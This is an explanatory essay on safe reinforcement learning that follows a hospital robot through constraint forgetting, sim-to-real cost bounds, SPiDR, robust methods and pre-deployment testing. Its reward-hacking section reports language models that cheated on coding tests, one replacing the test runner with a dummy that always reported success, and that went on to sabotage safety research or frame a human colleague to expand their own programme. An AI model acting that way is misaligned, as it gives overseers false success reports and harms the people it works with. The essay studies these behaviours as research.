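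DQNs are an old method, but later work also found forgetting in algorithms designed for safety. In 2019, Ray and colleagues had asked whether an agent would still respect its constraints after its task changed. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, the runner lost a leg or got one back. Under CPO, violations spiked again when an earlier condition returned. Safe EWC, which builds on elastic weight consolidation (EWC), avoided this. EWC penalises changes to the network parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Most of the methods tested could not both stay within the limit and retain what they had learned.

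An earlier study from the same laboratory, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), found that CPO forgot more than PPO with EWC, a combination with no safety constraint. In both studies the robot's body changed, so they are weaker evidence that a robot will forget a danger while it practises a single task. Under Lagrangian training, the hospital robot can also return to the shortcut without forgetting anything, because the multiplier λ oscillates.

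Freezing the policy stops the forgetting but does not restore what the network had already lost. In a simulator, engineers can check for this loss by starting test rounds right beside the emergency lifts. They could also start some training rounds there so that the network keeps getting that experience. If 5 per cent of rounds began beside the lifts and each had 20 more hazard steps than usual, the average cost per training round would rise by 1 and the cost rate by 0.01. This may not prevent forgetting, since replaying old catastrophes didn't help the DQN, but trying it would add few violations.

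### Violations that earn a reward

A simulator can also reward a violation by mistake. Suppose the hospital's scoring program counts a delivery as complete once the robot passes the ward door, even if it forced open a closed fire door on the way. If nobody lists forced doors as a cost, the cost rate stays at zero while every such delivery makes the next one more likely. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in how the environment measures success.

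Most of the recent evidence about the consequences of reward hacking comes from language models. The main study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025). *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes its design. The Anthropic team gave models knowledge of certain exploits, either in the prompt or through extra training on synthetic documents. The team then trained the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training environments, where an exploit could earn the reward without a correct solution.

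The models that learned to exploit the tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to general misconduct "emergent misalignment." *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, says that any of three countermeasures worked: preventing the exploits, adding varied safety training, or inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable.

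Outside researchers have had mixed results on the same question. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, rebuilt the experiment with four openly available models and three exploits. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can get its own programme expanded by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. The smallest model, after training on synthetic documents, framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials in one run and 39 per cent in another. Its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was only 12.8 and 10.0 per cent in the two runs. The same model also misbehaved slightly more after training without any available exploits, so the exploits may not explain the whole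 increase.

Yudelson and Ivanov gave their two models no advance knowledge of the exploits and used more varied environments. Both models learned to cheat, and one, GPT-OSS 120b, replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to new tasks, mainly ones similar to the training tasks, but scores on Anthropic's tests of wider misbehaviour stayed near zero. The exception was one test that the other model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes failed even before the training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition to misbehave, but they acknowledge that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned to produce one.

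Jose and Stastny (2026) did reproduce the spread in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail and the model had to cheat to pass. Misbehaviour rose as the model began to cheat, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. As a control, they trained the model on a repaired environment in which the exploits did not work.

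Jose and Stastny's inoculation runs bear most directly on the value of counting violations. The inoculated models also cheated, but on tests of wider misbehaviour they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Counting exploits during training could not have predicted this result. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation, and in two of their tests inoculated models had the highest rates of misbehaviour. But they tested only one small model, with one run per prompt, so I would give more weight to Jose and Stastny's results, which come from five runs per condition.

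Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, even under adversarial questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that had not read the documents. Combined scores were 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and 0.25 to 0.36 without them. The model's stated attitude to cheating was therefore a poor predictor of what it learned from doing it.

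It is unclear how much of this applies to robots, because there seems to be no comparable study of robot control. Jose and Stastny attribute the spread to an association between cheating and misalignment that the language model already has. A small network that learns to steer a delivery robot from scratch isn't trained on text and has no such association, so a habit of forcing fire doors is unlikely to turn into sabotage. But the robot would probably force similar doors elsewhere, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward. Inoculation wouldn't prevent this, because it leaves the rewarded habit in place, so the hospital would have to repair the scoring program.

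### Measuring the direction of the lesson

The hospital's shortcut shows how the same violation can teach opposite lessons. In the gradual version of the Lagrangian method, each update multiplies the odds of taking the shortcut by exp(η · (4 − 8λ)). With η = 0.1:

| Price λ | Hazard steps per round on the shortcut | Effect of one update on the odds of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | Multiplied by 1.27 |
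| 0.5 | 8 | Unchanged |
| 0.8 | 8 | Multiplied by 0.79 |

The cost rate does not distinguish between the three rows. To see whether training is making a violation more or less frequent, engineers would have to compare how often checkpoints from before and after a group of updates commit it when started in the same situations. A total still has some value as a warning. If it rises late in training, the environment may be rewarding something it shouldn't, and if a listed hazard never occurs, the policy has had no chance to learn from it.

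An experiment could test whether the direction of reinforcement matters more than the number of violations. Researchers would train the same simulated delivery robot in three versions of a building. The first would penalize forcing a fire door, the second would count it towards a delivery, and the third, which corresponds to the repaired environment of Jose and Stastny, would make it impossible. Robots penalized for forcing doors soon stop doing it, so the researchers would have to start some of those robots' rounds at a closed door until they had forced as many doors as the rewarded robots.

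The researchers would then freeze all the policies and test them in one building with correct scoring, starting the robots near closed doors and including floor plans that none of them had seen. If the robots penalised for forcing doors did it as often as those rewarded for it, the argument from direction would be wrong and the number of violations would matter. To test for forgetting, the researchers could continue training the penalised robots long after their last forced door and start a copy of each checkpoint in front of a closed door. If the robots were forgetting, later checkpoints would force more doors in these tests, even though the robots were still forcing none in training.

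The experiment would need more training runs than the three per environment in Safety Gym. When Jose and Stastny compared four runs that had the synthetic documents with five that did not, all four scored higher than all five. If the documents made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 126, or about 0.008, the figure they report. With only three runs in each group, the chance of all three scoring higher than the other three would be 1 in 20.

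## Why a policy that is safe in simulation can be unsafe in deployment

Suppose the hospital's engineers have avoided these problems. The scoring program is correct, the robot still avoids the lifts, and its final policy has an expected cost of exactly 4 in the simulator. But the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, so the real robot sometimes slides into the hazard zone when it brakes. The policy hasn't changed, but its expected cost on the real floor is above the limit.

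### How far the expected cost can move

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) bounds this change. The simulator and the deployment environment may differ in where episodes start and in how the state changes after each action, but an action in a given state has the same cost in both. Each step costs between 0 and c_max, and later costs are discounted by γ, so a policy's expected cost is at most M = c_max/(1−γ).

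Two numbers describe how much the simulator and the real environment differ. Both use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The first, ε_0, is this distance between the distributions of starting states. The second, ε_T, is the distance between the distributions of next states, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with earlier visits given more weight. If ε_T is 0.001, one can pair simulated steps with real ones so that, on average, they lead to the same next state 999 times in 1,000.

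The bound follows in three steps:

1. Let V(s) be the expected cost in the real environment from state s onwards. It lies between 0 and M, so a change in the starting states moves its average by at most M · ε_0.
2. Imagine a robot that makes its first t moves in the simulator and all later ones in the real hospital, and a second robot that switches one move later. Only one move separates them, and after it both continue in the real hospital. Their expected costs therefore differ by at most γ^(t+1) · M times the average distance between the next states at that move.
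3. A robot that switches before its first move is entirely in the real hospital, and one that never switches is entirely in the simulator. Adding up the differences from step 2 over all t gives at most M · γ · ε_T/(1−γ).

Together these give

|real expected cost − simulated expected cost| ≤ c_max/(1−γ) · (ε_0 + γ · ε_T/(1−γ))

If the maximum cost is 1 per step, γ is 0.99, the starting states are the same in simulation and deployment, and the dynamics error ε_T is 0.001, then M is 100 and the bracket is 0.99 · 0.001/0.01 = 0.099. The expected cost can then differ between simulation and deployment by up to 9.9. If the real limit is 25, with costs discounted in the same way, engineers have to train with a simulated limit of 15.1 to be sure of meeting it.

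One can read the 9.9 as roughly a 10 per cent chance that simulation and reality diverge during an episode, multiplied by the worst possible consequence. In that worst case, a robot that would have had no cost in the simulator has the maximum cost at every step in reality.

### Why the bound is often too loose to use

A limit of 25 is generous when the largest possible cost is 100. The hospital allows only 4 hazard steps in a round of 100, which is a discounted total of about 4 if the steps are spread evenly. Subtracting 9.9 gives a negative limit, which no policy can meet. The engineers would need a dynamics error of about 0.0001, or one wrong move in 10,000, to reduce the possible shift to 1. At an error just above 0.01, the possible shift reaches 100, so the bound no longer rules out any possible cost.

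Longer tasks allow a larger gap between a policy's cost in simulation and its cost in deployment, because the dynamics error is multiplied by 1/(1−γ) twice. With γ = 0.999, an error of 0.001 allows the cost to shift by 999, when the largest possible cost is 1,000.

Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose the simulator predicts that the robot will stop after 1 metre, and the real robot always stops after 1.001 metres. The two outcomes never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1, the highest possible value, just as it would be if the simulator were always wrong by several metres.

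As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. In this example it is simply 0.001 metres. Their bound for a single simulator is

real expected cost ≤ simulated expected cost + γ · L/(1−γ) · (average distance)

where L is the most that the expected future cost can change per metre of displacement. If L is 2, the millimetre adds at most 99 · 2 · 0.001, or about 0.2, which the hospital could easily allow for. But a finite L means that expected cost changes smoothly with position. A hazard zone with a sharp edge strains this assumption, since a millimetre can decide whether a step costs 0 or 1.

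A more basic problem with both bounds is that engineers can't calculate them without knowing the real dynamics. In their paper, As and colleagues acknowledge that L and the distance are unknown in advance and that estimating them takes data from the real system. An engineer with enough data to calculate the gap precisely could also use it to correct the simulator.

The bounds still show what the gap depends on. The dynamics error is an average over the places the final policy visits, so a badly simulated stairwell adds nothing to it if the robot never goes there. The error matters for safety only if the simulator underestimates the danger. A simulator that exaggerates every skid produces a robot that is safer in reality than in training, though perhaps slower than it needs to be.

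### Zero cost regret leaves the gap open

Neither bound includes a term for training history. If two runs produce the same final policy, its expected cost in the real hospital is the same, even if the robot broke the limit ten times in one run and ten million times in the other.

As and colleagues construct an example in which even a perfect training record does not help. In a hospital version of it, the robot starts by choosing one of two doors. Either door can lead to a busy wing, where every step earns a reward of 1 and costs 1, or to a quiet wing with no reward and no cost. The simulator underestimates the chance of reaching the busy wing by 5 percentage points for both doors. With γ = 0.99 and a cost limit of 54.45, the figures are:

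| Door | Chance of busy wing, simulated | Expected cost, simulated | Chance of busy wing, real | Expected cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 55% | 54.45 | 60% | 59.40 |
| Right | 50% | 49.50 | 55% | 54.45 |

Every policy meets the limit in the simulator. Strong violation regret is therefore zero for any learning algorithm, however it explores, and weak violation regret is zero or negative. The policy with the highest simulated reward always takes the left door. In the real hospital, that policy exceeds the limit by 4.95, and the only safe policy is to always take the right door.

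A cost rate of zero would be no more reassuring than the nonzero rate in this example. Suppose the simulated robot always stops 10 centimetres short of the hazard zone, so it incurs no cost during training. If the real robot needs 20 centimetres more to brake, it will stop 10 centimetres inside the zone every time. With the same extra braking distance, a robot that slid into the simulated zone thousands of times before learning to stop half a metre short of it would still stop outside the real zone.

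### Training on many simulators at once

Engineers seldom know exactly how slippery a floor is, but they can usually give a range. In domain randomisation, they draw values for physical properties such as friction, mass and motor strength at random from chosen ranges, and train a single policy in all the resulting simulators. Domain randomisation is the de facto tool for transferring policies from simulation to reality, according to As and colleagues. The natural way to apply it to a problem with a cost limit is to maximise the average reward over the simulators while keeping the average cost within the limit.

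A policy that is safe on average across simulated conditions can be unsafe in one of them. Suppose the shortcut takes 4 hazard steps on a dry floor, 8 on an ordinary one and 12 on a wet one, and the engineers train on all three equally often. The shortcut then averages 8 hazard steps, so the best policy is still the coin toss between shortcut and detour, which averages 4. In a hospital whose floors are always wet, the same policy averages 6.

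All the simulators can also be wrong in the same direction, as in the example with the two doors. As and colleagues tested whether a wider range would help. They trained policies for a simulated race car using a simplified steering model that ignores the forces between tyres and ground, then tested them in a simulator that includes those forces. In training, they randomised a throttle parameter that controls how fast the car can drive, first between 0.4 and 0.6 and finally between 0.1 and 0.9. The policies broke the limit in the test simulator even with the widest range.

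The race car was one of six simulated tasks in their comparison. In the other five, they varied properties at test time that had stayed fixed during training, such as the length of a pole, the friction under a four-legged robot or the mass of a Safety Gym robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation broke the limit in all six tasks, as did policies trained in a single simulator. The researchers chose these differences to be difficult, so the results don't show how often domain randomisation fails in ordinary projects.

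### Adding a price for disagreement

SPiDR stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". It makes the policy pay for entering situations in which the randomised simulators disagree. The method works as follows:

1. The engineers choose ranges for the physical properties and draw a number of simulators from them, as in ordinary domain randomisation.
2. The policy acts in one of these simulators. At each step, the algorithm gives the current state and action to n further simulators from the same ranges, and each predicts the next state.
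3. The algorithm calculates the variance of the predictions for every component of the state, such as position and speed, and adds the variances up. The sum v(s, a) measures the disagreement.
4. It replaces the cost c(s, a) of the step with c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a). The weight λ here is a fixed setting that the engineers choose, unlike the Lagrange multiplier.
5. An ordinary algorithm for constrained problems then trains the policy with the original limit and the new costs.

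Suppose n is 8, and the robot brakes on tiles near the lifts. Four simulators predict that it will stop after 1 metre, and the other four predict 1.2 metres. The variance is 0.01, so with λ = 10 the step gets an extra penalty of 0.1, even if the robot stays outside the hazard zone in all eight. On carpet, where the predictions agree, braking adds no extra penalty. The robot learns to slow down earlier on the tiles or to take another route.

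As and colleagues prove that the final policy is safe in the real environment if, for every state and action, the extra cost is at least as large as the gap term in their bound. That term is γ · L/(1−γ) times the distance between the real environment and the worst simulator. Engineers can't measure this distance, so they have to use disagreement between the simulators instead. A second theorem shows that this substitution works if the real dynamics lie close to the average of the randomised simulators, the randomisation ranges are not too wide, the set of states is bounded, and the predictions always have some minimum spread.

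Even under these conditions, the theorem bounds the distance by a multiple of v(s, a) plus terms for the remaining model error and the limited number of simulators. The model-error term does not vanish with more simulators, so λ must be large enough to make up for it. The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that reality is close to the simulators. If none of the eight includes freshly waxed floors, they may agree closely on a braking distance that is wrong for those floors, and the robot incurs almost no penalty for relying on it.

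The guarantee also requires that some policy can meet the limit with the extra costs included. A large λ makes this harder and can make the robot avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

### SPiDR on real robots

As and colleagues trained policies for two real robots entirely in simulation. The first was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal among three obstacles. Hitting an obstacle added a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy at the time, so harder crashes counted for more, and each time step outside the arena added a cost of 1. They tested each policy in five real trials. The second was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. Each time step added a cost of 1 if any joint was in the outer part of its range, where legs can collide with each other. For this robot, they trained policies from five random seeds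 and tested each policy in ten real trials.

SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit on both real robots. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots. The Go1 result was the same when the researchers switched the learning algorithm to PPO. On the race car, the safer policy also performed better, because the car trained with ordinary domain randomisation often overshot the goal.

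The researchers also tried the remedy the first bound suggests, which is to train with a lower limit. With simulated limits of 7.5 and 0, the real car's costs fell but stayed above the real limit. The test was somewhat unfair, since with a limit of 0 the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. According to As and colleagues, a lower limit is like adding the same extra cost everywhere, so it makes the car too cautious where the simulator is accurate.

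Choosing λ for SPiDR involved some real trials, so it is harder to judge how far the method worked without them. The recommended procedure starts with a λ that makes the extra cost about as large as the ordinary cost. Engineers then lower λ step by step on the real system until the measured cost is close to the limit. On the car, the researchers compared values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 gave a policy that was safe and reached the goal. They argue that a large enough first value makes even the first deployment safe, so later trials only improve performance. That is plausible for a toy car, but a hospital would have to know which value is large enough before using the robot with any patients.

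Tangri and Calliess independently tested SPiDR in three simulated tasks, using a more difficult simulator in place of the real world. SPiDR stayed safe in all three but earned less reward than their own method, which statistically tests each new policy before deployment. They also had to tune λ for each task with trials in the deployment environment. In a frozen-lake crossing task, the starting value of 120 made the limit impossible to meet, and they settled on 5.

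In three of the simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough for SPiDR to stay within the limit, and with up to 32 simulators, training took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomisation. The hospital could therefore add SPiDR to an existing training program with little extra computation, provided it can specify which properties of its floors, motors and visitors are uncertain.

### Meeting the limit in the worst model

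A robust CMDP replaces the average over simulators with the worst case. The engineers specify a set U of possible models and solve

maximise the lowest J_r(π) over all models in U, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d in every model in U

For the hospital, let U contain the dry, ordinary and wet floors. The shortcut has the most hazard steps on the wet floor, 12, so the robot may take it in at most a third of its rounds. This lowers the robot's expected reward from 8 to 7.33. On the waxed floor in the last column of the table, which is outside U, the shortcut has 18 hazard steps.

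| What the limit applies to | Share of rounds on the shortcut | Expected reward | Cost, ordinary floor | Cost, wet floor | Cost, waxed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of dry, ordinary and wet | 1/2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Worst of dry, ordinary and wet | 1/3 | 7.33 | 2.67 | 4 | 6 |
| Worst of all four | 2/9 | 6.89 | 1.78 | 2.67 | 4 |

If the real floor is waxed and U contains only the first three floors, the robust policy breaks the limit, because its guarantee covers only the models in U. The earlier bound still applies with the closest model in U in place of the simulator, so the real cost can exceed the limit by at most the possible shift between that model and reality. Adding the waxed floor to U restores the guarantee but lowers the reward further, and the engineers can add it only if they anticipate waxed floors.

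As and colleagues point out that robust CMDPs are hard to solve because the worst model for reward can differ from the worst model for cost. For example, wet floors may cause the most hazard steps, while crowded corridors delay the most deliveries. The Lagrangian method combines reward and cost into a single score, but no single model then represents both worst cases.

Kitamura and colleagues, who also devised the uniform-PAC algorithm, address this problem in a 2025 paper, *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. The epigraph form of an optimisation problem turns the objective into a constraint. Instead of asking for the highest reward, one sets a target b and asks whether some policy can make

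max(b − worst-case reward, worst-case cost − d)

zero or less. If one can, the target is attainable and b can go up, and otherwise it has to come down. The formula takes the larger of the two shortfalls instead of adding them, so each can use its own worst model.

In the example with three floors, suppose the target reward b is 7. The best policy takes the shortcut in 5/16 of the rounds, which gives a reward of 7.25 and a worst-case cost of 3.75. Both are better than required by 0.25, so the target is attainable. For b = 7.5, even the best policy has a reward 0.125 below the target and a worst-case cost 0.125 above the limit, so the target is too high. Trying values in between leads to 7.33, the reward in the table. Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm has formal guarantees of both safety and optimality, according to As and colleagues.

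Robust methods usually require large changes to existing training programs, so As and colleagues built SPiDR on domain randomisation. They compared it with RAMU, a robust method that scales to complex robots but has no formal safety guarantee. With RAMU, the Go1 robot followed the commands in about 12 per cent of trials and fell over in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial. But they trained RAMU in a single simulator with its default settings and suspect that it failed for lack of randomisation, so the result is weak evidence against planning for the worst case in general.

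### Two studies that moved to hardware

Some researchers accept violations during training but aim for none by the final policy. In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) observe that standard constrained methods still produce violations in Safety Gym even when the cost limit is zero. They attribute this to a cost signal that arrives only after a dangerous action. Once the violations stop, the agent can forget the danger, as the DQN did.

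Their algorithm uses a safety index that rises before an accident happens. For collisions it is

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k · (rate of change of d)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest safe distance, and σ, n and k are settings. Take σ = 0, n = 2, k = 3 and a safe distance of 2 metres. A car that stands 4 metres from an obstacle has an index of 4 − 16 = −12. If it is approaching at 5 metres per second, the index is −12 + 15 = 3, which is already positive although the car still has 2 metres to spare. The policy must choose actions that keep the index below zero, or bring it down if it is too high.

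Ma and colleagues report that the converged policy had zero violations in every test environment. They make no such claim for the training phase, in which the algorithm has to learn from experience how each action changes the index. They also ran a driving policy in a "hardware-in-the-loop" test, where a real autonomous-vehicle controller makes the decisions and a simulation supplies the car and the road. This kind of test can reveal, for example, that the controller reacts too slowly. But if the simulated car has perfect brakes, the test can't reveal that a real car with worn brakes would bring the index down more slowly than it fell in training.

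In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (October 2026), Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues train a policy to fly a small drone between obstacles to a target, then use it to fly a real drone. They write that because all training happens in simulation, "intermediate violations carry no physical consequence", and that they aim for a safe final policy.

Their cost depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle and rises as the drone approaches it. They don't limit the total over a flight, since a low total can include a brief collision. The limit applies to a smoothed maximum of the costs of the individual steps:

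(1/κ) · ln(average of exp(κ · cost) over all steps)

This formula gives a single dangerous step much more weight than the ordinary average does. If one step in 100 has a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0, the ordinary average is 0.01, but the formula gives 0.54 with κ = 10.

Tan and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, however long training has lasted, it will later produce a policy whose cost exceeds the limit by no more than any chosen small amount. The run that alternated between costs of 0 and 50 under a limit of 25 also has this property. The theorem covers only the cost in the simulator.

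After training, the policy flew a physical drone without further adjustment. It did so despite at least one error in the simulator, which assumes that the drone always reaches the commanded rotation speed by the next time step. The test was still partly artificial. The policy received the exact position and size of every obstacle, and the obstacles were virtual cylinders, with real objects standing in for them. The successful transfer is therefore evidence about flight control, but it does not show how well a drone would avoid obstacles it had to find with a camera.

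The driving test still used a simulated road and the drone test still used virtual obstacles, so in both cases a program supplied the policy's information about its surroundings. The hospital robot would have to perceive a corridor full of visitors for itself. Those visitors might also behave differently than they do in the simulator, for example by standing still in front of the lifts instead of stepping aside.

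## Testing the trained policy before it is deployed

Before the hospital installs its robot, the engineers need evidence about the frozen policy the robot will run. They have thousands of safety measurements from training, but most came from other versions of the policy.

### What a training curve leaves out

A training curve usually shows the average cost of recent episodes, and a slightly different policy produced each of them. If the expected cost climbs steadily from 2 to 6 over the last 100 rounds, a curve that averages over those rounds ends at about 4, which is the hospital's limit, but the last policy has an expected cost of 6.

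Policies also behave more randomly in training than in use, because the agent has to explore. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated racing car that drew its actions at random from learned probabilities. When they made it always take the most likely action during testing, its probability of crashing fell by roughly half. The same change can make a policy worse when there is a cost limit. A robot that takes the shortcut in 51 per cent of rounds has an expected cost of about 4.1. If engineers switch off its randomness, it takes the shortcut every time and its cost rises to 8. Engineers therefore have to test the policy exactly as it will run.

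Choosing the best checkpoint adds another error. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have an expected cost of 5, and the engineers run each for 20 rounds and keep the one with the lowest average. The averages will differ by chance, and the lowest will typically be around 3. The chosen checkpoint will look comfortably safe, even though its expected cost is still 5.

### A fresh test of the frozen policy

The remedy is to test the chosen policy again on rounds that played no part in training or selection. The engineers freeze the network, fix how it picks actions, decide on a number of rounds n, and draw new starting conditions. With an average cost m and a standard deviation s in those rounds, the policy passes if

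m + 1.645 · s/√n ≤ d

The left-hand side is an approximate 95 per cent upper limit on the expected cost, so an unsafe policy passes the test at most about one time in 20.

Suppose the hospital's final policy takes the shortcut in 45 per cent of rounds, so that its expected cost is 3.6, with a standard deviation of about 4. It passes about half the time when tested on 270 rounds, and needs about 1,070 rounds for a 95 per cent chance of passing. A policy with an expected cost of exactly 4, such as the coin toss, is safe by the hospital's definition but fails 95 per cent of the time, however many rounds the engineers run. They therefore have to train for an expected cost somewhat below the limit if they want to demonstrate safety afterwards.

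If the policy fails the test and the engineers test their second choice, then their third, each additional test is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass by luck.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Averages work well for hazard steps, which happen in almost half of the rounds. They say little about a collision that injures someone once in 100,000 rounds. If a policy fails with probability p per episode, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

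p ≈ 3/n

for large n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. A hundred clean episodes therefore support only the claim that the policy fails less than 3 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. To claim less than one failure in a million, the engineers need about three million clean episodes. If one of the episodes ends in a failure, they need about 4.7 million. (An appendix by Uesato and colleagues puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p episodes above 50 per cent, but by the formula printed beside it the chance is e⁻², or about 14 per cent.)

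A robot that makes 100 real rounds a day would take 82 years to complete three million. A simulator might do it in days, but the result would apply only to the simulated hospital. If the simulated floor is drier than the real one, three million rounds without a failure don't show that the robot is safe on the real floor. The rounds also have to be independent draws from the conditions the robot will meet, so replaying 50 recorded mornings 60,000 times each does not count as three million rounds.

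### Finding failures with the help of earlier ones

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a more efficient way to test in simulation. They observed that earlier versions of an agent fail far more often than the final version, and often in similar situations. A second network can therefore learn from those earlier failures which situations to test.

The network, a failure predictor, estimates the probability of failure from a starting condition, such as the shape of a racetrack, together with how far training had progressed and how much random noise the policy used. It learns from episodes already recorded during training, so it needs no new data. The researchers left out episodes from the beginning of training, when agents fail constantly.

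The predictor can be badly wrong about how often the final agent fails and still be useful. Suppose early versions of the hospital robot hit a trolley parked at a blind corner in one round out of 10, and the final version does so in one out of 100,000. A predictor trained mostly on the early versions will overestimate the final version's failure rate. But if the blind corner is still the hardest case, the predictor will rank it first, and the engineers will test it first.

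Uesato and colleagues searched for failures by drawing 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions, running the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating this until the agent failed. They also used the predictor to estimate the overall failure rate, which requires correcting for hard cases being more common in the test than in reality. Suppose a trolley stands at the corner in 1 per cent of real rounds, the robot hits it once in 1,000 such rounds, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. If half of 10,000 test rounds include the trolley, the engineers should see about five collisions. The trolley is 50 times as common in the test as in reality, so each collision counts as 1/50. The estimate is 5 · (1/50)/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary random testing would probably produce no collisions in 10,000 rounds.

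The researchers tried both uses on the racing car, where any collision with a wall counts as a failure, and on a simulated humanoid, where a fall does. The search figures are medians over five agents.

| Episodes needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
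| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The median speed-up in the search was 198 times for the car and 3,100 times for the humanoid. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall, random testing needed more episodes than the humanoid's entire training, which took fewer than 300,000.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to choose a checkpoint. They compared 50 versions of a humanoid from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The version they found with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one found by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, and the last version was not among the best. Falls had become so rare that training hardly reduced them any further.

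Violations in training are therefore useful data for testing, and a low cost rate means there are fewer of them. If the humanoid had never fallen in training, the predictor would have had no failures to learn from. But the number of falls is a poor guide to their value, which depends on whether they resemble the failures that remain in the final policy. When the researchers restarted the final humanoid from the exact poses that had led to falls in training, they typically needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and for one agent the method found none. The agent had learned to handle those poses without becoming reliable in general.

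Uesato and colleagues trained the racing car on tracks with sharper turns than it would face in the test, and this reduced its final failure rate roughly 20-fold. The harder tracks presumably caused more crashes during training, so the result is another reason not to avoid crashes in simulation.

The method fails if the final agent has a weakness that none of its predecessors had. The correction keeps the estimated failure rate right on average as long as the predictor never gives any situation a zero chance of failure. But if the predictor rates a dangerous situation as safe, a test of ordinary length will probably miss the danger and underestimate the failure rate. The engineers can also run random tests, which at most doubles the work.

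### Judging a policy from another policy's data

Testing the new policy in the real hospital would answer the question about the floor, but it would put patients at risk. If the hospital already has a robot with a safe baseline policy, its engineers can use records of that robot's real rounds to estimate how safe the new policy would be.

They do this by importance weighting. Each recorded episode receives the weight

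w = product over all steps of π_new(a|s) / π_base(a|s)

so that episodes the new policy would produce more often count for more. Suppose the baseline takes the shortcut in 25 per cent of rounds and the new policy in 45 per cent. A recorded shortcut round then has a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8. In 100 rounds on an ordinary floor, the baseline takes about 25 shortcuts with 8 hazard steps each, and the weighted average cost is 25 · 8 · 1.8/100 = 3.6, which is the new policy's expected cost. If the real floor is wet and a shortcut takes 12 hazard steps, the same calculation gives 5.4. The engineers learn that the new policy would break the limit of 4 without ever running it, while the baseline stays safe at a cost of 3.

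The example is simple because the robot makes only one choice per round. When policies differ at every step, the ratios multiply. If the new policy is 10 per cent more likely than the baseline to take each of 100 recorded actions, the episode's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, so that one episode can dominate the average. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that very large weights like this give the estimates a heavy upper tail, which makes confidence limits hard to calculate. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out that the method requires the baseline's action probabilities, and that if the new policy has no randomness, any episode in which the baseline acted differently gets a weight of zero.

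The baseline must also sometimes take each action the new policy takes. If it never takes the shortcut, its records contain no hazard steps, and the weighted cost estimate for a robot that always takes the shortcut is zero. The same gap makes reward estimates too low, which is harmless for someone who wants a cautious lower limit, but a cost estimate that is too low makes a dangerous policy look safe.

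### Separating the choice from the test

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses weighted returns to compute a lower confidence limit on a policy's reward. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (HCPI), by the same researchers (2015), uses such limits in a complete procedure for finding and testing a new policy. The user specifies a minimum performance and an acceptable error probability δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to search for one promising candidate and tests it on the rest. If the lower limit reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in use.

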